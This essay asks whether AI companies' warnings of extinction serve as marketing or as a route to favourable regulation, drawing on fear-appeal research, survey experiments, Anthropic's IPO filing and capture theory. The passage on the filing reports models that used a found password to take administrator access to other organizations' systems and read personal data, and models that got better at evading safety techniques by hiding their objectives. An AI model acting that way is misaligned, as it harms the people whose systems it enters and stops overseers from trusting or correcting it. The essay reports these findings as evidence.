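A fear appeal tries to persuade people by describing a threat, usually along with a way to avert it. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte published the best-known model of how fear appeals work. In the model, people first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If they aren't worried, they ignore the message. If they are, they judge whether the remedy works and whether they can carry it out. If they think both are true, they try to control the danger, for instance by giving up smoking. Otherwise they try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or getting angry at whoever brought it up.

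Anthropic's announcement of Mythos fits the model well because it came with a remedy, Project Glasswing. Companies that maintained important software could join, everyone else could install the patches, and both steps would probably help.

Extinction fits Witte's model much less well. An AI company that says it can make superintelligence safe offers a remedy that may work, but ordinary people can't carry it out. They can only support the company, buy its products or vote for politicians who will regulate it. The "rescue" half of the pattern is useful to a company because it gives frightened people somebody to rely on when they can do very little for themselves. It's unclear from Witte's model whether relying on a company calms people in the same way as giving up smoking.

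In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of studies of fear appeals, covering 248 samples and more than 27,000 people. Most of the messages were about health, and none came from AI companies. On average, the fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions or behavior by 0.29 standard deviations compared with a milder message or none. The typical person who saw the frightening message ended up further in the desired direction than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 standard deviations (about 67%) for messages that assured people they could avert the threat, and 0.21 (about 58%) for messages that didn't.

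These numbers partly support the critics. Fear appeals persuade people, and they seem to work about twice as well when they include a remedy. But the messages with and without a remedy mostly came from different studies that also differed in other ways, so the remedy may not explain the whole gap. The analysis also found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, although Witte's model predicts that they will with people who see no way out. A company's warning could therefore have some effect even if it offered no rescue.

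The larger problem for a company is that anyone can propose a different remedy for the same threat. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an even more frightening danger than Amodei does, and their remedy is to stop companies like his. So a company that has convinced people AI might kill them still has to convince them that it should be the one building AI.

### Only the builder understands

A company can win that second argument by claiming that nobody else knows enough to control the danger. Bristow and colleagues quote a critic's summary of the message to regulators: "you should be scared out of your mind, and only we can help you". In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) also complains that the dominant firms present themselves as the only credible authorities on safety.

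Expertise helps people persuade. In a 1951 experiment, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on several topics, one of which was whether anyone could yet build a nuclear-powered submarine. Some students thought that article came from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. Others thought it came from *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. Across the topics, the trusted sources changed many more minds at first, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared. The students remembered some of the arguments but no longer connected them with the source. Later researchers could reproduce this delayed effect only under certain conditions. When it does occur, people who dismissed a chief executive's warning may come to worry about AI anyway, which would make the danger more credible more than it would improve the company's reputation.

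The developers know things that others don't, such as the details of the unpatched flaws that Mythos found, but much of this advantage comes from having access to the models. The UK's AI Security Institute measured Mythos's hacking ability within weeks of being able to use it. Amodei has offered to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which would weaken any claim that only Anthropic understands its models. His offer therefore counts against the idea that he is trying to protect such a claim.

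Expertise in AI doesn't settle how dangerous it is. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun assess the risk so differently that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. A regulator who deferred to the people who built the technology would still have to choose which of them to believe.

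### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Many critics think the warnings persuade people to focus on the wrong risks. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The present risks that concern these critics include biased decisions about jobs or loans, disinformation, surveillance and the loss of privacy.

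The complaint is older than ChatGPT. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the wonderful stories in books about superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. El Louadi argued in November 2025 that people come to accept present harms as the "inevitable price" of averting an apocalypse. He also argued that no AI had ever shown sustained self-improvement. That claim looks weaker now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but his point about present harms doesn't depend on it.

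Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the argument from newspapers and blogs so that they could test each step:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI. It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves. It lets companies turn public discussion toward future risks. And it leads politicians to concentrate on future AI when they propose laws.
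2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does today.

For each effect, they asked whether it had occurred, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI had indeed grown nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation, and that the investment had led to the warnings. They also thought executives were prominent because of their wealth and power. Tobacco and energy executives had dominated debates about their own industries too, usually by playing down the risks.

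They found little sign that companies or politicians had stopped paying attention to AI's present harms. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, Pichai called the results unacceptable and the company took the feature offline. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

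Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because attention isn't always a fixed quantity. People who start worrying about one danger from AI may start worrying about others too. Some policies help with both kinds of danger. A company that frightened politicians to avoid regulation would also run a considerable risk of being regulated more. They concede some trade-offs, since removing bias from training data, for example, would do little to stop a superintelligence.

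The paper's analysis shows that the distraction argument is much weaker than its popularity suggests, but it doesn't rule out distraction. ChatGPT could have caused most of the investment boom and the warnings a small part of it. Present harms could be getting more attention than in 2022 but still less than they would have without the extinction statement. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause. This doesn't make the reasoning wrong, but he is hardly a neutral judge of whether such letters do harm.

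### What Hoes and Gilardi found

Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction argument directly in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They registered their hypotheses in advance and let nobody take part twice. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

The researchers assigned people to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Depending on the study, everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter. In the third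 study, people gave all three ratings.

People who had just read about extinction did not, in general, care less about immediate harms than the control group did, as they should have if extinction distracts people. In the first study, they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points out of 5. In the second, they thought the impact of immediate harms would be smaller, by 0.42 points on a scale from 1 to 10. This second result is the best evidence for distraction in the data, but the researchers were testing dozens of hypotheses, which makes a few chance findings likely, and once they corrected for this it just missed the usual threshold for significance. The larger third study did not find the same effect.

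| Effect of existential-risk headlines on ratings of immediate harms (1 to 10 scale) | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| How much the harms would matter | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| How likely they are | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Neither figure from the third study is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the study was large enough for that result to be informative. The plausible effects on either rating, calculated from the published figures, range from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of 0.3 or 0.4. At most, then, the headlines distracted people slightly.

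People in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the two kinds of harm about equally for impact. A year after the extinction statement, these participants were still more worried about bias, disinformation and lost jobs than about existential harms.

### Agendas, funding and regulators

The experiments measured what individuals thought just after reading five headlines, whereas most critics worry about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) notes that the findings leave open whether talk of existential risk affects the public agenda, funding, whose expertise counts and what regulators focus on.

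Warnings about extinction can take an institution's time away from problems such as bias, even if nobody worries about bias any less. Suppose a legislature has ten days a year for hearings on AI and gives four of them to extinction. It then has six left for everything else. A foundation's grants and a newspaper's front page are limited in the same way. A survey of the legislators or the public would not show this distraction, because their concern about bias would be unchanged.

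A few people can also change an institution's priorities. Bareis recounts that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement's key phrase to the European Parliament in September 2023. If the statement changed the Commission's priorities, that mattered more than a shift of a tenth of a point in the average opinion of several thousand Americans. Britain's House of Lords heard the same warnings but, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, concluded that the apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

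Timing also limited the experiments. By February 2024 the control group had lived through months of news about AI and extinction, including the two open letters of 2023, so the experiments could measure the effect of five more headlines but not how the earlier coverage had affected everyone. The researchers didn't ask whether people trusted AI companies more after reading about a catastrophe, so the results can't confirm or refute the idea that frightened people turn to those companies for protection.

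To find out whether the warnings drew resources away from present harms, researchers would have to track a limited resource, such as a regulator's staff or a foundation's budget, from before the warnings to well after them. They would also need a comparison, perhaps a country where the warnings got little attention. The study of US Senate hearings comes closer to this than any survey experiment can. Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that organizations working on AI ethics kept their funding while talk of extinction grew, which counts against the simplest version of the argument. That evidence can't show how much money those organizations would have received if the executives had kept quiet.

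## Does warning pay? Investors, customers and public opinion

A warning can convince people that AI is dangerous without making any money for the company that issued it. The fourth premise of the accusation is that the company does gain. In the commercial version, the money comes from investors and customers, although fear could just as easily drive them away.

### From danger to valuation

In 2015 Sam Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there will be great companies". Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* repeats the remark to ask how anyone could hear it and do nothing. It also comes close to what critics think the companies are telling investors:

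1. If AI could destroy civilization, it must be extraordinarily powerful.
2. Anything that powerful could do much of the work that employers now pay people to do.
3. The market for it is therefore a large part of the world economy.
4. So a leading AI company is worth a trillion dollars or more, even if it earns little today.

Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, sums up the first two steps by joking that an AI that can wipe out civilization "can surely handle some work emails". He doesn't deny the danger. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt. Serazio replies that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement. He thinks a merely useful product would not justify the spending on AI, because the technology is so expensive and its business model so speculative.

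The second step is the weakest, because a dangerous technology isn't necessarily useful for everyday work such as email. A hydrogen bomb could help end civilization but has no such use. An AI that helps an amateur make a pathogen may be dangerous because of that one narrow skill.

Andrew Ng, who accused large companies of stoking fear in 2023, gave a fuller list of motives a year later in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter to his newsletter's readers. He thinks people who know AI well have several incentives to frighten others about it:

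- Companies that train large models can get governments to burden their competitors, including open-source ones.
- Entrepreneurs can excite investors, since a technology that could destroy the world "has to be worth a lot".
- Fear is a cheap way to get attention.
- A company can play the savior by promising that its AI, unlike its competitors', will be safe. Legislators can do the same with a bill.
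- New rules create business for anyone who helps AI companies comply with them.

Ng also describes how someone could become an alarmist without planning to. A mild warning earns praise, the praise encourages a stronger warning, and eventually the speaker feels obliged to stay consistent. Ng attributes the investor motive to only "a few enterprising entrepreneurs", and he says any particular person's motives are hard to guess.

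A warning can raise or lower a company's value, depending on what investors conclude about the strength of its models and the costs it will face. Suppose an investor thinks an AI company is worth $5 trillion if its models can replace most office workers and $1 trillion if they can't, and gives the first outcome a 20% chance. The company is worth $1.8 trillion to her. After a frightening announcement, she decides the models are stronger than she thought and raises the chance to 30%, which brings her valuation to $2.2 trillion. If she also expects lawsuits, regulation and nervous customers to reduce that value by a fifth, her valuation falls to $1.76 trillion, slightly below where it started.

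The chance of extinction should hardly affect which shares a purely selfish investor buys, because if AI kills everyone, shares in Anthropic and Coca-Cola will be equally worthless. A warning that AI might leak a bank's records is worse for the developer's share price, because the bank could sue. Critics therefore have a better argument than the one they usually make, which is that talk of extinction makes AI sound enormously powerful while giving investors little risk that they could avoid by buying other shares.

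### Raising money without the warnings

If warnings of danger attracted investors, one would expect every AI company to issue them. Meta doesn't, and Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (March 2026) listed it with Amazon, Google and Microsoft as planning to spend a combined $650 billion. However, Meta has a hugely profitable advertising business and can pay for much of its AI without having to excite investors.

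Mistral, which doesn't campaign on AI's dangers either, is a better comparison because it is a start-up. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. Anthropic raised $13 billion the same month at a valuation of $183 billion. A critic might attribute the gap to an "apocalypse premium". State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026), an article on a marketing firm's website, uses that term for the extra value a company gets by seeming dangerous instead of merely useful. But Anthropic also had far more revenue than Mistral.

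Elon Musk's xAI is a poor example of a company that prospered without warnings, because Musk has been warning about AI for longer than most of his rivals. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) identifies SpaceX as xAI's owner. SpaceX raised about $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, but it also sells rocket launches and satellite internet.

So a company can raise a great deal of money without warning that its technology is dangerous, though warnings might still help it raise more.

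The timing of two hopeful essays may be evidence against the idea that AI developers raise money by warning of doom. Altman published *The Intelligence Age* nine days before OpenAI announced in October 2024 that it had raised $6.6 billion. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* came out that month, about six weeks before Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic.

In 2026 the order was different. Anthropic proposed a conditional pause within days of filing confidentially to sell shares, and Amodei called for a slowdown about six weeks before the public filing. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. In June, Bode had predicted that doomsday talk would get louder before the share offerings, while *State of AI* had predicted that "existential" would give way to "enterprise-grade".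 Bode was right about the speeches, but the July break-ins and the faster pace of AI research could explain the alarm just as well as the offering.

These two critics both think the warnings are marketing, but they drew opposite predictions from that view. Because the theory can explain both a hopeful essay and a gloomy one as salesmanship, the timing of either essay does little to support it.

### Selling to customers

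The companies' paid advertising is cheerful. Serazio studied more than 70 AI commercials and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. In others he mentions, AI organizes a book club or writes a child's fan letter. If the companies thought danger attracted ordinary customers, they would presumably mention it in their commercials. Serazio would answer that the warnings and commercials work together to sell the technology, because the warnings make it seem powerful and the commercials make it seem acceptable.

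Business customers may be buying protection from the dangers of AI. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) writes that AI's enormous risk and potential are in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, but also that the company courts businesses by emphasizing how safety-minded it is. Customers have no reason to pay extra for a careful supplier unless they have heard that AI is dangerous, but if they hear too much about the danger, they may put off buying AI from anyone.

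*State of AI* argues that the second reaction is winning. It says danger appeals to people who want to feel early, but repels a purchasing manager whose job is "to not get fired for choosing a reckless vendor". It adds that, according to Cal Newport, the more sober investors have privately asked founders to stop terrifying customers. The claim about investors is plausible, but it is a secondhand account of private remarks by unnamed people, and it would need a named investor or a leaked email to be strong evidence.

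### A worried public

In a poll published by the Associated Press and NORC on October 8, 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In a Quinnipiac University poll in September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026).

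It is hard to tell how much of this worry the companies caused. In March, six months before Amodei called for a slowdown, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from the previous April. Much of the worry is about work, and 70% in the same poll expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main fear was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He could have come to fear this without hearing a chief executive's warnings, although Amodei warns about jobs too.

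People can also believe that AI is very dangerous and do little about it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. In the survey, 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. The voters who thought extinction likely but did not name AI made up 25% of the sample, or more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. People who give this risk low priority as voters may do the same when they choose software, which would help to explain how AI companies can alarm the public and still gain customers.

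Public hostility can still hurt the companies in other ways. Anthropic told investors that opposition to data centers could limit the computing power it depends on, though the complaints it listed were about land, water, electricity and the environment. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that politicians had begun to see AI leaders as a "monumental political liability". Public fear could also lead to new rules, which might hurt the companies or help them.

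### A softer tone, for a few months

In spring 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old from Texas who, police said, was carrying an anti-AI document. Two days later someone reported gunfire near the house. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then told the *San Francisco Standard* that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. He said the industry needed to explain much better why AI would be good for people and their families.

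Gizmodo notes the irony that executives who had warned of catastrophe for years were now telling everyone to calm down. It calls the early warnings "as much a sales tactic" as an earnest prediction, and says the executives were doomers when it was convenient.

Fear of violence is a simpler explanation for the change to calmer language. Altman published a photograph of his husband and child, hoping that it would discourage the next attacker, and that fear is a better reason to soften his language than a share offering. The softening probably did suit OpenAI commercially, but it's impossible to separate the two motives because either could have led to the same words.

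The new tone didn't last. By September Altman was again calling for the industry to slow down, though he had learned that a frightened person might harm him. This is only mild evidence that he was not warning purely for profit, because saying nothing would also have had drawbacks once Amodei's essay was in the headlines.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file an S-1, a document that describes its business and the risks of investing in it. Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, 2026. Ortutay counts 93 pages of risks out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600.

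The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing doesn't mean much. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words on its risks. But Mills considers Anthropic the first company in modern history to go as far as disclosing existential risk.

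Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy a company's shares can sue it if the document it filed to offer them to the public contains a false statement about something important, or leaves out something buyers needed to avoid being misled. They generally don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The directors, the officers who sign the document and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care.

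*Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (State of AI, September 2026) argued that talking about extinction had helped Anthropic's brand but would start to hurt the company when it filed to go public, because an S-1 is a legal document that hostile senators and plaintiffs' lawyers can quote. The article predicted that Anthropic would describe the danger in its S-1 as a risk of reputational harm, legal liability and regulatory trouble.

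In its IPO filing, Anthropic warned that AI might take harmful actions at scale with no human involved, and that a serious incident at any frontier company could hurt its own business. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) quotes a passage saying that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the losses after a catastrophe. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus.

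Anthropic worded its key sentence about extinction cautiously. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company wrote that "concerns have been raised", inside the company and outside it, that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is true as long as somebody has raised the concern, and Evan Hubinger had done so publicly in September. The threat of a lawsuit therefore guarantees that people at Anthropic are worried, but not that they are right. The law also punishes a company much more for leaving out a risk than for including one that never happens, so a cautious lawyer would have wanted the sentence whatever the executives believed.

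The statements about past events are stronger evidence, because a court could establish whether they are true. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic also wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. A company trying to impress investors might boast that its model can hack, but it would have little reason to add that it may be losing the ability to tell how well the model behaves.

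Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing closely and thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and that Anthropic tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. This is some of the best evidence against the investor argument, because if talk of extinction raised the share price, Anthropic would have had good reason to include more of it in the S-1.

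A critic could reply that investors had been hearing a more forceful version for years and didn't need it repeated. The founders also connect power and danger in their letter in the filing, writing of AI that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". This reverses the investor argument by starting from AI's power and inferring the danger.

Anthropic also told investors that its warnings could cost it money. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company listed investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas as possible results of its public positions, but expected to keep speaking out. These are risks that lawyers thought worth listing, and they don't measure how much the company has actually lost.

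### What $81 billion can and cannot prove

Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each in its initial public offering (IPO). *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it instead sold 980 million at $83, raising about $81 billion, more than any previous IPO. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion.

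Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the quarter before. That growth is enough to explain why investors want the company, so their interest is weak evidence that five years of warnings attracted them. Investors were buying despite several worries, including a possible AI bubble, growing anti-AI sentiment and a regulatory crackdown by the new Congress. The warnings may have contributed to the last two.

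Revenue explains only part of the valuation, however. The $1.5 trillion price was about 22 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Most of that valuation is a bet on how powerful and profitable later models will be, and a warning could have influenced that bet. Nobody knows what the shares would have sold for if Amodei had spent those years talking about routine office uses of AI instead of its dangers. The price could have been lower because AI seemed less important, or higher because fewer people were afraid of it.

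### Separating the warning from the product

Financial economists measure the effect of news on a share price with an event study. They estimate how the share would normally have moved that day, given what the whole market did, and subtract this from how it actually moved. They attribute the difference, called the abnormal return, to the news.

Alarming and impressive news about AI usually arrive together, which makes the effect of a warning hard to measure. When Anthropic said that Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release, it also said that Mythos could do things no earlier model could. If a listed company's shares jump after such an announcement, investors may be responding only to the new ability. To isolate the effect of the warning, researchers would have to compare how shares move when a company announces a stronger model without any alarm, when it issues a warning with no new model,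 and when it does both.

Anthropic's shares have traded only since November 19, so there have been few trading days with a warning, and the price moves a lot for other reasons. On the first day, the price fell 13% between the opening and the close. If unrelated news typically moves the shares by 4% a day, researchers would need about 125 separate warnings to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% effect.

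An experiment would be quicker. Researchers could describe an invented AI company to professional investors, with the same revenue and growth each time, and ask what they would pay for it. Half the investors would also read a warning from its chief executive that future models could cause a catastrophe. Separately, half would see independent test results showing exactly what the current models can do. If investors take the warning as evidence that the current models are powerful, it should raise the price mainly among those who haven't seen the results. If it raises the price just as much among those who have, they must have another reason to pay more, perhaps that they expect stronger models later or trust a company that seems honest. If it lowers the price in both groups, the investor argument is wrong. Repeating the experiment with purchasing managers would show whether the warnings also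 help to sell the product.

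## Does warning win favourable rules?

A warning that does nothing for a company's share price could still benefit the company if it persuades a legislature. Critics disagree about what the AI companies want from governments. Ng and LeCun think they want strict rules that smaller or more open competitors couldn't survive. Other critics think the companies talk about safety so that governments will leave it to them, which would mean weak rules or none. Both accusations are called regulatory capture, and people often make them together. But a company can hardly want the same bill to be both strict and weak, so evidence for one accusation tends to count against the other.

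### Why an industry might want regulation

The first accusation rests on a theory from the University of Chicago economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He asked why American oil refiners had sought quotas on imported oil, which cost the country $5 billion a year or more, instead of cash from the Treasury. He thought cash would have attracted new refiners, who would have taken a share of it. He proposed that any industry with enough political power will try to control who can enter it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

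Stigler's evidence on trucks shows how an industry can turn a rule with a respectable purpose to its own advantage. In the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which can damage roads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more. Stopping at a second station doesn't make a truck damage the road more, but it puts the truck in competition with the railroad.

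Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although people now treat him as the father of capture theory. His claim was also too sweeping. Even ProMarket, the publication of a Chicago research center named after him, has run an essay that lists "Stigler overclaims" first among the article's weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman prefers a milder version, summarized in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), in which a safety rule can do good on balance and still favor big companies. For instance, an established drug maker can prove that a new drug is safe and effective much more easily than a small one can. So a rule that helped Anthropic against its competitors could also be a good rule.

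Stigler also observed that small companies often do better in politics than in the market, a point that critics of the AI companies tend to leave out. The government gave the smallest refineries oil quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%. An industry leader that asks for regulation may therefore get a rule that spares its smaller competitors.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

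Bruce Yandle added the moral half of the theory in 1983, when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. He had expected companies to oppose costly regulations, and was surprised to meet some that feared economists like him would get the rules abolished. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, he compared this to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the laws because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers because the laws shut down their legal competition for a day.

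The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, applies this to AI, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and the big developers as the bootleggers. It grants that such an alliance need not be cynical, since people in an industry can share the campaigners' worries. It also makes a good case that the developers have a motive to escape competition, since the lead in AI has passed back and forth among five or six companies and the price of AI of a given quality has fallen by about 80% since 2023. But the institute doesn't name any AI law that has kept a competitor out. It recommends that private bodies govern AI instead of the state, which is roughly what the second group of critics suspects the companies want.

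A company that builds AI and warns about it plays both of Yandle's roles, the Baptist and the bootlegger. Its sincerity matters less here than in most arguments about the warnings, because it would profit from favourable rules even if it believed what it said.

### A cost that only the small company notices

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, contrasted this with the better-known tactic of cutting prices until competitors go bankrupt, which requires the company to lose money first. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard that excludes rivals while costing the dominant company almost nothing. In their model, raising rivals' costs is profitable if it lets the dominant company increase its price by more than its own average cost rises.

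Suppose a new rule costs every AI developer $10 million a year in audits and paperwork. A large developer with $1 billion in annual profit would lose 1% of it. A small developer with $100 million in sales and $8 million in profit would start losing $2 million a year and close. If the large developer then picks up $60 million of those sales and keeps 20% as profit, it gains $12 million, which is $2 million more than the rule costs it.

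| Annual profit | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $1,000 million | $8 million |
| Rule for everyone | $1,002 million | Closes |
| Rule that exempts small developers | $990 million | $8 million |

Two million dollars would barely pay for the lobbying. The tactic becomes attractive when there are many small competitors, or when their troubles let the large company raise its prices. With $5 billion in sales, a price rise of half a percent brings in $25 million, even if no competitor closes. The last row of the table matters most for AI. If the law exempts small companies, the large one pays for the rule and gets nothing back.

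There is good evidence that costs like these reshape industries. Singla (2023), in *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, used machine learning to estimate what significant American regulations cost companies between 1970 and 2018. When costs rose, sales and profitability fell at small firms and rose at large ones. According to another ProMarket article, this happens because compliance hurts every firm, but the survivors share the customers of those that close. *Measuring the Impact of Regulation on Small Firms* (2014) notes that small firms suffer more when a larger part of the cost is fixed, but that the cost may not be worth worrying about if the total is small enough.

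A frontier developer spends so much on computing that an extra $10 million wouldn't affect its ability to compete. Anthropic's most dangerous competitors are Google and OpenAI, and no plausible amount of paperwork would drive either out of business. The first accusation is much more believable if the victims are start-ups or companies that release open weights.

### Experts who feared weak rules

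For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked AI policy experts what regulatory capture would look like. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most interviewees were American, and the researchers approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They counted industry influence as capture only if it had led to a policy that harmed the public.

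Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak regulation or none at all. Only three suggested that companies might use AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted it. One said developers were not yet trying to create regulatory barriers to entry because they had not yet turned AI into a successful business. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic now takes in billions of dollars a quarter. The other said such barriers were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars, which is still a strong argument.

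In the interviews, a former congressional staffer offered a more modest version of the first accusation, suggesting that large companies might want to write their existing practices into law. They would then have nothing new to pay for, while competitors would have to catch up.

In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said companies influence policy by steering which problems people discuss. The experts described an industry that spreads arguments against regulation, although a warning of extinction would be another obvious way to steer discussion. Most of them did not think American AI policy had been captured yet. The interviews took place before the biggest legislative fights began, so they are better evidence of what informed people feared than of what companies later did.

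### What the industry tells politicians

Birhane, Angius and colleagues looked for capture in news reports in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They listed 27 methods of capture, from lobbying to hiring former officials, and two people read each of 100 articles and marked every method they found. Seventy-five of the articles came from Reuters and dated from around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. The other 25 came from a collection the researchers had built up while discussing capture.

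They found 249 instances. In 49 of the articles, they also found a story justifying what the companies or governments were doing. The most common story, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15, followed by appeals to the national interest and then competitiveness. None of the 11 recurring stories was that AI is dangerous.

This is some evidence against the idea that companies get their way by frightening governments, but the study wasn't designed to test it. The two readers who classified the articles could have put a warning about superintelligence under "hyping technologies". The numbers also depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' own collection but only 3% of the Reuters articles. Before they discussed their differences, the two readers had chosen exactly the same methods for just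 21 of the 100 articles. The Reuters articles end in March 2025, a year and a half before the companies called for a slowdown.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied about 15 hours of testimony from six US Senate hearings on the oversight of AI in 2023 and 2024 and found three dominant ideas: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and America has to lead. Fear was not among them, though these hearings seemed the most likely place for it to dominate, since Altman, Amodei and Bengio all testified. Industry supplied many of the witnesses, though the paper gives the total as 21 in one place and 16 in another.

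Senators often repeated these ideas without the caveats. Altman said AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems couldn't. At the next hearing the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, said the AI genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal said he didn't expect a pause, although some of the experts who testified before him had called for one.

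Leach looked for shared assumptions and didn't count how often each one came up, so the paper doesn't show that warnings were rarer than promises. Altman told the senators that his worst fear was causing "significant harm to the world". Still, both studies suggest that when the industry wants something from politicians, it mostly promises them growth and victory over China, which Meta and Nvidia can do as easily as Anthropic can.

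### Safety research as a reason to wait

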